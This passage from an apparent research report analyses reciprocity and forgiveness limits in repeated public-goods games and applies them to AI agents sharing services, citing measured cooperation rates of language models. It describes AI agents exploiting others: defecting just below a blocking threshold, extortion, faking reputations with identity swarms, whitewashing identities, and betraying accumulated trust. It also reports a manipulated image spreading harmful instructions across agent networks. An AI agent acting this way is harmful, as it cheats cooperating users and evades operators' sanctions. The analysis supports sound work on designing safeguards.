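| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Without crosstalk or slips, forgiveness only helps the defector, so the best amount is zero. With a little crosstalk, some forgiveness is worthwhile because it stops the defector's influence from spreading between cooperators. When crosstalk is frequent, forgiveness can no longer prevent the spread, so limiting the defector's payoff becomes more important and the best amount of forgiveness falls again.

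At every level of crosstalk in the table, the amount of forgiveness that gives players the largest advantage over the defector is far below the largest safe amount. With γ = 0.25, players who forgive 7 per cent of defections earn 0.77 more per round than the defector, while players who forgive 48 per cent barely match it. But the more forgiving players earn more themselves, about 1.8 per round compared with about 1.5, because they recover more often from the defections that crosstalk passes on.

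## How cooperation is lost or kept as strategies drift and learn

The limits on forgiveness and unreliability assume that residents keep the same strategy. But agents copy one another and adjust their strategies based on what they earn, so p and q can change. This can move a population from well inside the limits to outside them. Most research on how this happens uses two-player games, as do all the studies below.

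### How forgiveness drifts

As long as everyone cooperates and nobody makes a mistake, all strategies with p = 1 earn the same, from strict tit-for-tat to always-cooperate. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) explains that copying therefore favours none of them, so the population's average forgiveness can rise or fall by chance.

A defector's payoff depends only on the population's average forgiveness, so in a very long game between pairs, defectors can invade once that average exceeds the limit for generous tit-for-tat, 1 − h/g. In the running example the limit is two thirds, so a population of strict tit-for-tat players becomes vulnerable once unconditional cooperators have replaced more than two thirds of them. The same reasoning applies to groups under the unanimity rule, but the limit is lower. With b = 3 and c = 2 in groups of twenty,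 defectors can invade once average forgiveness exceeds 0.35.

Suppose a single unconditional cooperator appears in a population of N agents that otherwise play strict tit-for-tat. The number of its copies is as likely to go up as down, so the chance that they reach two thirds of the population before dying out is about 1.5/N. That is 1.5 per cent for 100 agents and 0.15 per cent for 1,000. But if agents in both populations try new strategies at the same rate, the larger one also produces ten times as many newcomers, so size alone gives no protection against this drift.

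Occasional slips favour more forgiving strategies. In the running example, residents that forgive 30 per cent of defections and slip once in a hundred moves earn 0.968 per round. A newcomer that slips as often but forgives 60 per cent earns 0.975 among them, because it returns to cooperation sooner. More forgiving newcomers keep a small advantage until the residents' p − q falls to h/g, which is also the point at which defectors can start to invade.

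### The cycle of cooperation and defection

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations with three strategies: always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Their populations went round a cycle:

1. Everyone defects. A few tit-for-tat players appear, lose little to the defectors and gain from meeting each other. With some luck they become common enough to take over.
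2. Everyone now cooperates, and always-cooperate spreads by chance.
3. Once always-cooperate is common enough, a defector earns more than anyone else.
4. Defectors spread at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. If too few tit-for-tat players remain to stop them, the population returns to full defection.

Of the three strategies, only always-defect does strictly better against itself than the other two do against it. Even so, Imhof and colleagues found that a population can spend almost all its time playing tit-for-tat.

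Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity*, allowed newcomers to use any reactive strategy. Tit-for-tat again led to more generous strategies, but the population kept cycling instead of staying with them. They also removed individual strategies to test the effect of each, and found that tit-for-tat was a weak catalyst for cooperation, while always-cooperate was a strong catalyst for defection.

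García and van Veelen call the third step an indirect invasion, because always-defect can enter only after a harmless newcomer has made the population vulnerable to it. They report that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative or not, can be invaded indirectly. More sophisticated strategies don't prevent this. In their view, the level of cooperation depends more on how agents explore new strategies than on how much they can remember or work out.

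### Why a few defectors can protect cooperation

Many simulations assume that new strategies appear so rarely that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears. Tkadlec and colleagues raised the mutation rate, the chance that an agent adopts a random strategy instead of considering whether to copy someone. In one set of simulations, 100 agents chose among always-defect, always-cooperate and a generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1, and the cost of cooperating was 70 per cent of the benefit it gave. At mutation rates of 0.4 per cent or less, almost all agents defected almost all the time. At rates between about 2.5 and 6 per cent, most agents played generous tit-for-tat and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative.

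Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps supplying reciprocators to a defecting population until there are enough of them to do well together. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperating population, which puts overly forgiving strategies at a disadvantage. When the simulations left out always-cooperate, cooperation no longer peaked at intermediate mutation rates, because there was no drift toward always-cooperate for mutation to prevent.

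The second effect is easy to calculate in the running example. Suppose 1 per cent of the population always defects. In a very long game against a defector, always-cooperate loses h = 0.5 per round and strict tit-for-tat loses almost nothing, so always-cooperate earns 0.005 less per round on average. If agents copy by the rule in the first section with β = 10, and defectors stay at 1 per cent, the chance that one unconditional cooperator's copies reach two thirds of the population changes as follows:

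| Population size N | No defectors | 1 per cent defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | less than one in a trillion |

The disadvantage per round is the same in both populations, but in the larger one the copies have to increase by hundreds instead of dozens, with the odds slightly against them at every step.

### A thousand agents instead of a hundred

Nowak's 2026 simulations cover much larger populations. In each generation, every agent picks a random partner for an infinitely repeated game, so each agent plays two games on average. Each agent then either mutates or compares its payoff with a random agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. Strategies can respond to both players' moves in the last one or two rounds, so they include many that are not reactive. Mutation favours strategies whose probabilities of cooperating are close to 0 or 1, and cooperation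 was much less common without this bias.

Nowak studied how cooperation is lost in a donation game where cooperating costs 95 per cent of the benefit. Generous tit-for-tat can then forgive at most 5 per cent of defections, which leaves very little room for drift. The populations alternated between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. Cooperative periods typically ended because reciprocators had drifted into forgiving too much.

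With 100 agents, more mutation always made cooperative periods shorter. With 1,000 agents and β = 10, a mutation rate of about 0.03 per cent made them last around 50,000 generations, about two and a half times as long as when mutations were very rare. Nowak's explanation is that mutation can give a large population a mix of strategies, which slows the drift to always-cooperate. In a small population, mutants mostly disrupt cooperation.

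Mutation also shortened the periods of defection at every population size. When mutations were very rare, these periods lasted about 270,000 generations with 100 agents and 80,000 with 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent, they lasted a few hundred generations. Much of the gain from diversity therefore comes from escaping defection sooner, not only from holding on to cooperation.

With 1,000 agents and stronger selection (β = 100), the population was in its cooperative state more than 90 per cent of the time at mutation rates from 0.03 to 4 per cent. Above about 5 per cent, mutation introduced random strategies faster than selection could remove them, and the population stayed between cooperation and defection. Selection could also be too strong for cooperation, because reciprocators could then almost never spread in a defecting population.

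When agents remembered two rounds, the median rate of cooperation at about the same cost was 54 per cent with 100 agents, 97 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 10,000. Nowak also raised the cost to 99 per cent of the benefit for agents that remembered one round. With β = 10, cooperation failed altogether in populations below about 2,500, but with β = 100 it was nearly complete among only 1,000 agents.

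### Learning in small steps

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, each agent works out which small change in its own p and q would raise its payoff fastest, and moves a little in that direction. This method is called gradient ascent, and an agent's learning rate sets how far it moves. Agents never copy each other.

Whether an agent should cooperate more depends on its partners. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which two players cooperate over a very long game. Player 2 cooperates with probability p₂ after player 1 cooperates and q₂ after it defects, so

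x₂ = q₂ + (p₂ − q₂)x₁.

Player 1 earns gx₂ − hx₁ per round. Substituting for x₂ gives

gq₂ + [g(p₂ − q₂) − h]x₁.

Raising either p₁ or q₁ increases x₁. This pays if the expression in square brackets is positive, which means

**p₂ − q₂ > h/g.**

This is also the condition for keeping always-defect out of very long two-player games. It does not depend on player 1's strategy. If the partner is responsive enough, player 1 gains by becoming more reciprocal and more forgiving, and otherwise it gains by becoming less so. With several partners, player 1 has to weigh gains with some against losses with others.

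In the main simulations, 2,500 agents started with random values of p and q, and every agent played every other. The benefit was 1 and the cost 1/2, so cooperating more raised an agent's payoff only with partners whose p − q was above 1/2. One in eight random strategies meets that condition. All agents had a learning rate of 0.2 in one version, while in the other the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average.

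In both versions, forgiveness collapsed. Most partners were too unresponsive to make cooperation worthwhile, so agents reduced both p and q, and fast learners soon came close to always-defect. Slow learners had barely changed by then, and afterwards they mostly faced defectors. Against a defector, an agent uses q in almost every round and p almost never, so slow learners gained a lot by lowering q and almost nothing by lowering p. Those that had started with a high p therefore gave up their forgiveness but kept their reciprocity.

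Eventually every agent's q reached its minimum of 0.001, which represents a small rate of slips. With equal learning rates, average reciprocity was higher at this stage, but no agent had a very high p, and the whole population ended up always defecting. With varied rates, more agents were already defecting, but some had kept a p high enough to reward one another for cooperating. Reciprocity then spread through the population, forgiveness recovered, and after about 5,800 steps every agent's p had reached its maximum of 0.999.

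Wolfe and Plotkin checked that the outcome depended on the mix of strategies at the unforgiving stage by changing the learning rates from then on. The varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat when given equal and sufficiently low rates, and the uniform population still ended in defection when given varied rates.

They also proved that, if q stays at its minimum, all agents move towards tit-for-tat whenever the population average of (gs − h)(1 + s) is positive, where s is a partner's p − q. The first factor is the gain or loss from cooperating more with that partner. The second reflects how often the partner cooperates with a defector, and so how often the defector has a chance to return cooperation. With g = 1 and h = 1/2, a tit-for-tat player contributes about 1 to the average and a defector −1/2. If just over a third of the agents play tit-for-tat and the rest defect, even the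 defectors gain by becoming more reciprocal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the varied population began to recover before meeting it.

### Settling at the limit, and recovering from disturbances

Once p was at its maximum, average forgiveness rose towards 1/2, the limit for generous tit-for-tat at these payoffs. A few very forgiving agents then lowered their p, because they could defect on lenient partners and rarely be punished. The other agents became less forgiving in response, which made exploitation less profitable. All but one of the exploiters returned to full reciprocity during the main simulation. In a much longer run with a smaller sample of the agents, the last one did too, and the population moved slowly towards generous tit-for-tat.

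This outcome gives nearly the highest possible payoff but leaves no safety margin. At the limit, p − q equals h/g, so every opponent earns the same whatever it does. If all agents have the same strategy and its p − q falls even slightly below h/g, each agent gains by lowering both p and q. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that such a population never returns to generous tit-for-tat if its members also share a learning rate that is not too large.

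One test started with 250 agents playing generous tit-for-tat and raised every agent's q by one millionth. With equal learning rates, the population fell all the way to defection. Varied rates also left the population destabilized, but slow learners kept enough reciprocity to bring it back. A broader test moved random fractions of the population by random amounts in random directions, 500 times each for equal and varied learning rates. The populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, while no agent did in those with equal rates.

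Varied learning rates do not guarantee cooperation. At some low ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation helped. In populations of ten, runs with the same settings also ended differently, whereas in populations of 1,000 nearly all of them ended the same way.

### Whether diversity helps for the same reason

In both kinds of model, diversity keeps some reciprocators in the population while most agents defect. In copying models, mutation supplies them, because copying can eliminate a strategy and only mutation can then bring it back. In learning models, slow learners preserve reciprocity that already exists but cannot create it. Wolfe and Plotkin found that random noise in the learning steps could have the same effect as slow learners, even when all learning rates were equal. Among isolated pairs of noisy learners, however, 98.9 per cent still fell below 5 per cent cooperation.

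Protection against excessive forgiveness works differently in the two models. Under copying, forgiveness can drift because it doesn't affect payoffs while everyone cooperates, and a steady supply of defectors counters this drift by making forgiveness lower payoffs. For gradient learners, q stays where it is if everyone cooperates and nobody ever slips, because changing it has no effect on an agent's payoff. With slips, learning pushes q towards the limit, and the other learners can exploit agents that go past it. Variation in learning rates matters mainly after that, when the population needs reciprocators to recover.

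If users replaced their agents' instructions with those of more successful users, they could not tell from good payoffs in a cooperative population whether the agents they copied had become too forgiving. Somebody would have to test those agents against a defector. If developers instead retrain each agent to raise its own payoff, the greater risk is updating all the agents at the same pace. Staggered updates could leave some reciprocators in place, though their users would earn less while most other agents defected. Giving every agent the same new instructions at once fits neither model and would remove whatever diversity the population had.

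None of these simulations covers larger groups, where it is less clear how well diversity would work. Under the unanimity rule with b = 3, c = 2 and groups of twenty, a 1 per cent share of defectors means that 17 per cent of residents have at least one defector in their group. Forgiveness then lowers residents' payoffs by about 64 times as much as in pairs, so selection against leniency is far stronger. But a population that already forgives 30 per cent of defections can tolerate only 1.2 per cent defectors at that group size. A mutation rate that protects cooperation in pairs could therefore destroy it in a large group.

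## What the model's quantities mean for deployed AI agents

To apply the limits to the rate-limited service, its operator needs a value for each quantity in the model. Assistants cooperate by limiting their use of the service and defect by overusing it.

| Quantity | Meaning on the shared service | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| n | the assistants that slow down when one of them overuses the service | throttle one assistant at random times and see whose response times improve |
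| b | the total benefit to all users when one assistant holds back | add up those improvements and value them |
| c | what that assistant's own user gives up | count delayed or dropped tasks and value them |
| δ | the chance that the same assistants share the service in the next round | record how long groups stay together |
| p | the chance of holding back after all the others did | take the share of such rounds in which the assistant held back |
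| q | the chance of holding back after at least one other did not | do the same for the remaining rounds |

The group size n can differ a lot from the number of accounts. Overusing one server slows only the assistants routed to it, while overusing a shared daily quota affects every assistant.

The benefit b and cost c are the hardest to know, because the operator sees requests and response times but not what the service is worth to users. The limits depend on b and c only through the ratio b/c, but they are sensitive to it. In a very long game in groups of twenty, perfect reciprocators can forgive 35 per cent of defections if b/c is 1.5, but only 18 per cent if it is 1.2. Payment records can help where agents buy services, since a buyer presumably values a service at no less than its price. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 157 days of such records, covering 66 million agent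 transactions worth about nine cents each on average.

To measure δ, the operator must first decide what a round is. A round lasts until assistants can see the result of their choices and respond. If the service publishes usage once an hour, a round lasts an hour, however fast the assistants are. Changes in membership also complicate the measurement. If each of twenty assistants has a 1 per cent chance of leaving after every round, each stays for a hundred rounds on average, but the full group stays together for only five or six. The hundred-round figure is the better guide if newcomers read the last published count and react to it as the old members would.

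An assistant can fail to return cooperation because of an outage, a refusal, a misread count or a user's instruction to finish a job no matter what. An offline assistant makes no requests, so it appears to cooperate here, where cooperating means holding back requests, but the same outage would count as a defection if cooperating meant correcting errors in a shared database. Forgiveness can mean, for example, retrying with an agent that failed to deliver or extending more credit to one that has not paid.

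Estimating p takes many rounds in large groups. For unforgiving agents in groups of twenty, the limit on non-reciprocity is 4 per cent, and it takes about 75 rounds without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that an agent is below it. In groups of a hundred, the limit is one failure in 140, and the same confidence takes about 420 rounds without a failure. Forgiveness is harder to estimate because it can be observed only after a defection, and defections are rare in a well-behaved group. If an assistant has faced only 30 rounds with a defection and forgiven nine, its true q could be from about 15 to 50 per cent.

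Developers can create those chances by testing agents against scripted partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) placed each of five commercial models in a six-player game with partners that always contributed nothing, always contributed a fair share, always contributed the maximum, or copied the group. Testing copies of one model against each other would not have been enough, because the copies might never have defected.

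### How a type of agent spreads

The model assumes that strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Among deployed AI agents, this can happen in four ways, and a type of agent can also spread without earning more.

Users may copy each other's set-ups, which is close to the copying in evolutionary models. Willis and colleagues point out that users usually don't know what strategy their own assistant follows. A copied set-up may therefore have a different p and q from the original.

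Which model users choose also depends on whom they compare themselves with. Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation among users of their five models, using payoffs from games in which a group might lose its savings if it contributed too little. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, because a player who contributes less than the rest of the group earns more than they do. In larger, randomly mixed populations, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided that the risk of loss was moderate or high. Users who compare results only with others on the same overloaded server would likewise see the defectors doing best.

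Developers who choose one model over another are also copying what works, but one decision can change thousands of agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, so always-defect might not start out rare. If an update made one assistant in twenty overuse the service, defectors would immediately make up 5 per cent of the population, more than the 4 per cent that groups of twenty can tolerate when residents forgive a fifth of defections.

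Further training resembles gradient learning more than copying, because it changes an agent's behaviour in small steps towards a higher score. All copies of a model usually change together, which resembles equal learning rates, and equal rates made recovery harder in the simulations of pairs.

Agents can also imitate behaviour they see while running, which is easy to confuse with reciprocity. An assistant that overuses the service because others just did may be following a rule with a low q. The strategy has spread only if the assistant's rule has changed, and that change need not raise its payoff. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they interacted. The limits on p and q do not protect against this, because they work by making defection less profitable.

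### Where deployed agents depart from the model

In the model, every agent has the same costs. If one user in a group of twenty has an urgent job and a cost of 2.5 instead of 2, that user gains by always defecting once the others forgive more than 18 per cent of the time, while the rest have no reason to defect until forgiveness reaches 35 per cent. Unequal costs therefore lower the limit on forgiveness, because the limit depends on the user who gives up the most by cooperating.

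Real assistants decide how many requests to send, so their choice is not simply yes or no. If the others count at least 90 per cent of full restraint as cooperation, an agent that shows exactly 90 per cent saves a tenth of h, which is 0.19 per round in a group of twenty, and nobody responds. A fixed cut-off therefore allows partial defection at any value of q. If agents instead respond in proportion to the shortfall, the limits can loosen, because a small lapse draws only a small reaction.

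Groups are unlikely to form at random. If assistants from one provider tend to share a server, defectors will meet each other more often than they would in random groups, and the population can tolerate more of them. But an exploiter that can choose its group will look for the most forgiving one, so the limit then has to hold in the most lenient groups, not just on average.

The calculations also assume that lapses are independent, but agents built on the same model may lapse together. If a fault makes all twenty members of a group lapse in the same round, cooperation suffers no more than it would from a single lapse. For unforgiving agents in a very long game, the limit on non-reciprocity rises from 4 per cent to 35 per cent if lapses always coincide. The group can then tolerate more defectors, but its breakdowns are larger. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures as a risk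 because everything that depends on the model fails together.

Poor observation tightens the limits in two ways. An assistant may blame another for a slowdown that a hardware fault caused, or miss a real defection. If these errors have probabilities e and f, p and q move towards each other, and their difference becomes

(1 − e − f)(p − q).

In pairs, this is the quantity that must exceed h/(δg). Private mistakes do more harm in groups under the unanimity rule. If each of twenty strict reciprocators independently misreads a cooperative round 2 per cent of the time, at least one of them wrongly defects after about a third of such rounds. Publishing one count for everybody prevents the agents from disagreeing about what happened, even if the count is occasionally wrong.

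Many deployed agents can remember more than one round, which should loosen the limits if they use the longer record. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied language-model agents' memory and the continuation probability δ in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither made much difference to how well the agents did, although a higher δ makes cooperation more worthwhile in theory.

### Exploiters that keep being forgiven

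An invader gains nothing extra by cooperating just often enough to keep the residents cooperating, provided the residents forgive at random and remember only one round. In a very long game with groups of three, b = 3 and c = 2, such an exploiter might defect once, cooperate until the group has recovered, and then defect again. It earns more than the residents only if they forgive more than two thirds of defections, whereas always-defect does so once they forgive more than half. Solving for the exploiter's best reply shows that no strategy averages more than the residents' 1 per round if q is below one half.

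Forgiving a fixed allowance of defections is much easier to exploit than forgiving at random, because an assistant can defect up to the limit without risking punishment. Suppose a service shared by twenty assistants blocks any that overuse it in more than 5 per cent of rounds. An assistant that always overuses it is soon blocked, but one that overuses it in exactly 5 per cent of rounds never is, and it earns 1.09 per round while the others in its group earn 0.99. The damage is limited, though, since each assistant would still earn 0.95 if all of them used their full allowance.

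Extortion works differently because it relies on the other players adapting. Hilbe and colleagues give the example of an extortioner whose group-mates earn on average 80 per cent as much as it does. The group-mates still earn more by cooperating with it than by defecting, so agents retrained to raise their own payoffs may learn to keep cooperating with it. Testing agents only against always-defect would not reveal this behaviour.

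### Acting against the defector alone

Knowing who defected could change the results more than any other departure from the model. Assistants that see only how many agents defected can punish a defector only by withdrawing from the whole group, which also punishes the cooperators. The service's operator can usually see each account's requests, so it can slow or block the defector's account.

Suppose the residents always cooperate, and the operator excludes known defectors but lets each one back in with probability q in every round. An excluded agent's share of the benefit goes unused. A player with i residents among its group-mates then earns ig − h as a resident and qig as a defector. If a share x of the population defects, i averages (1 − x)(n − 1), so the two earn the same when

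**x = 1 − h / ((1 − q)(n − 1)g).**

With b = 3, c = 2 and q = 0.2 in a very long game, the tolerated shares of defectors compare as follows:

| Group size n | Everyone withdraws (unanimity rule) | Operator excludes the defector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 32% | 31% |
| 20 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 17% |

In large groups, exclusion multiplies the share of imperfect cooperators a population can tolerate, because one defector no longer ends cooperation among the rest. Exclusion does slightly worse in groups of three, where the residents keep contributing even when too few others contribute to make it worthwhile. It also prevents one member's lapse from causing the others to stop cooperating.

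Where no operator can exclude an agent, the others can check a defector's reputation before dealing with it, or withhold favours from it in separate one-to-one dealings. Hilbe and colleagues name pairwise incentives, alliances and central institutions as ways to sustain cooperation in large groups. They add that each of these uses resources, so its existence also needs explaining. An agent may prefer to leave the sanctioning to others, just as it may prefer to leave the restraint to them.

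Tewolde and colleagues compared several such mechanisms using six language models. Their three-player public goods game is the running example at half the size (b = 1.5 and c = 1), with 1 added to every payoff, so each player gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and tested these mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see what each of them did in the last three rounds.
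- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent history. In one version they also see the history of their partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public and depends on how many of them delegate.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

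| Mechanism | Average payoff | Share of the possible gain | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 3% | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 1.17 | 33% | 1.50 |
| Reputation | 1.05–1.09 | 10–17% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 1.24 | 47% | 1.50 |
| Contracts | 1.44 | 88% | 1.50 |

The last column comes from a simulation that started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly gave those with higher payoffs a larger share, as if users were switching to them. This selection removed what little cooperation there was without a mechanism, but brought cooperation close to the maximum with repetition, mediation or contracts.

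These results suggest that agents need a way to act on what they know about a defector. Players in the repeated game could see who had defected but could respond only by withholding a contribution from everyone. A contract can make defectors pay cooperators directly, and contracts worked best before selection. Information about new partners helped much less. Across the games, models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors could make interactions worse for everyone.

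The comparison doesn't show what reputation would add to a stable group, because the reputation treatment also changed the partners every round. The near-perfect scores after selection are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because selection acted only on six general-purpose models. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built for a specific purpose to future work. Contracts also require someone who can enforce the payments.

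### Cheap identities and mistaken sanctions

Sanctions against an agent work only if it cannot easily return under a new identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the term "whitewashing" for dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again. Where new identities are easy to create, others have to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves.

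The model shows how expensive a new identity must be. A defector that joins a fresh group of cooperators under a new name every round earns (n − 1)g each time, which is h more than a resident earns. A new identity must therefore cost more than h, or 1.85 in a group of twenty with b = 3 and c = 2. A waiting period can replace the fee. If newcomers receive nothing for k rounds and the operator detects defection after m rounds, whitewashing does not pay as long as

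k > mh/(b − c).

In groups of twenty, making newcomers wait two rounds is enough if detection is immediate. If detection takes ten rounds, newcomers must wait nineteen rounds, and honest newcomers lose those rounds too.

A good reputation can also make a final betrayal more profitable. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which an agent's reputation determines how much business others entrust to it. The agent can build trust, exploit it once on a large scale and abandon its identity. Reputation alone may then fail to deter the agent, but financial penalties can change its incentives. A fixed entry fee could also fail to deter it if the amount at stake kept growing.

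An agent can also fake a reputation. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent registers many identities and uses them to raise its own score until another agent trusts it. The paper proposes tying each identity to a verified person or organisation, so that endorsements from one source no longer count as independent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swarms of individually valid identities as a threat, so checking that each identity is valid is not enough. It also lists swapping the model behind an identity. An ordinary update could cause a similar problem, because the agent would keep a record that its previous model had earned.

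Ramji and colleagues instead tried to make reputations expensive to fake, without requiring anyone to verify identities. Their method rates a seller by following chains of past payments from sellers that a buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

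Sanctions can also punish innocent agents, because competitors may submit false complaints and even an honest monitor makes mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of agents always defect, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags 2 per cent of the honest agents. About two thirds of the agents it flags are then innocent. Hammond and colleagues warn that better monitoring could expose users' private activity, and that an agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats as well as for cooperating. They also point out that automatic commitments are dangerous if nobody can stop one that was triggered by mistake.

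Some forgiveness is therefore still useful when the operator knows, or thinks it knows, who defected. Suppose the operator wrongly excludes each honest agent with a probability of one in a thousand per round. If exclusion is permanent, half of the honest agents are gone after about 700 rounds. If the operator instead readmits each excluded agent with a probability of 10 per cent per round, only about 1 per cent of honest agents are excluded at any time. With this readmission rule, a lone defector in a group of twenty would earn about 0.3 per round if the operator caught every defection, while the residents would earn close to 1.

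## How language-model agents reciprocate and forgive in pairs

Most research on how language models reciprocate uses the two-player prisoner's dilemma, usually with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At these payoffs, perfect reciprocators can forgive at most half of defections in very long games without letting always-defect invade. The limit falls to 44 per cent in games expected to last ten rounds and to a third in games expected to last four. If games last two rounds or less on average, even strict tit-for-tat cannot keep defectors out.

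### From GPT-4 to newer models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection. They call this unforgiving, but it was mostly a failure to return cooperation. Strict tit-for-tat would have defected in round 2 and cooperated again in round 3, because its partner cooperated in round 2. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating, in round 3 according to the 2023 preprint.

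The researchers also told GPT-4 how many rounds there would be, which makes defection the rational choice in every round. When they told it that its partner would defect only once, it still defected every time, which earned it the most points possible. Its refusal to cooperate may have been exploitation as much as punishment.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) measured forgiveness more directly. In five-round games, a GPT agent told to be fair cooperated only about 2 per cent of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

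Newer models also forgive very little. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always-defect. The table gives the measured p and q for six of the models. The last two columns show how often two agents with these rates would cooperate with each other if both cooperated in the first round.

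| Model | Reciprocity p | Forgiveness q | Cooperation over ten rounds | Cooperation in a very long game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.928 | 0.045 | 76% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.917 | 0.041 | 73% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.836 | 0.003 | 51% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.775 | 0.028 | 44% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.015 | 36% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.628 | 0.004 | 27% | 1% |

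These models all forgive far less than the limit allows. They sometimes don't return cooperation, and because they almost never forgive, it is hard for a pair to resume cooperation after a lapse.

The last two columns are rough because the measured rates average over many kinds of partner and include the tenth and final round. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, so it probably returned cooperation about 87 per cent of the time in earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round, even though its partner could no longer respond.

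GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini defected whatever their partners did, so agents running on them would be close to always-defect from the start. Affonso also found large shifts between generations. Overall cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all of these, and after such large shifts it is unsafe to assume that they have a similar p and q.

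### The agent's own last move

Language models' choices depend on their own last move as well as their partner's, so their strategies are not purely reactive. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, where they ran seven evolutionary tournaments and recorded how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. One tournament had 20 agents, four of each of five types: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that played at random, and a Bayesian program that guessed its partner's strategy and chose the best reply. Each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round.

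| Chance of cooperating after | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| the model defected, its partner cooperated | 65% | 32% | 16% |
| the model cooperated, its partner defected | 63% | 47% | 9% |
| both defected | 40% | 16% | 15% |

All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation but returned cooperation much less often when they had just defected themselves. They were therefore not reactive, since a reactive model's top two rows, which measure reciprocity, would match, as would its bottom two, which measure forgiveness. A single figure for p, like Affonso's, combines the two situations in the top rows.

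Claude 3 Haiku was by far the most forgiving model, probably too forgiving to keep out defectors. If each model cooperated in the first round and then followed the rates in the table, in games with ten expected rounds, a newcomer that always defected would score about 33 points per game against Claude 3 Haiku agents, which score about 30 against each other. The newcomer would score only 24 against GPT-4o mini agents and 19 against Gemini agents, well below the 28 to 30 that agents of either kind score against their own copies.

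The tournament did not test this, because it had no always-defecting agent. The random players died out by the fourth of five phases, and after that Claude 3 Haiku mostly met cooperative partners. It finished with five agents, while GPT-4o mini fell to three and Gemini and the Bayesian program rose to six each. The models could see up to 20 earlier moves, so Claude 3 Haiku might have stopped forgiving a partner that never cooperated.

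How often a model forgave also varied with its partners. In a tournament against mostly classic strategies, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16 per cent of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 47 per cent here. When the researchers kept adding a random player to the classic strategies, the rate rose from 16 to 23 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 3 to 11 per cent for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as adaptation to a noisier setting. But the rates average over all of a model's partners, so a different mix of partners could produce the same change without any adaptation.

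### Survival when games are short

The other tournaments started with two copies each of ten classic strategies, one Gemini model and one OpenAI model. After each phase, strategies gained or lost copies according to the square of their relative score. The three tournaments below used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini and differed only in the chance that a game ended after each round.

| Chance of ending | Expected rounds | Gemini: cooperation | Gemini: final copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: final copies |
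|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

When games were very short, Gemini switched to defection and grew to more than two thirds of the population. The rest played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out by the third phase. No reciprocal strategy could have kept defectors out of the population with games this short.

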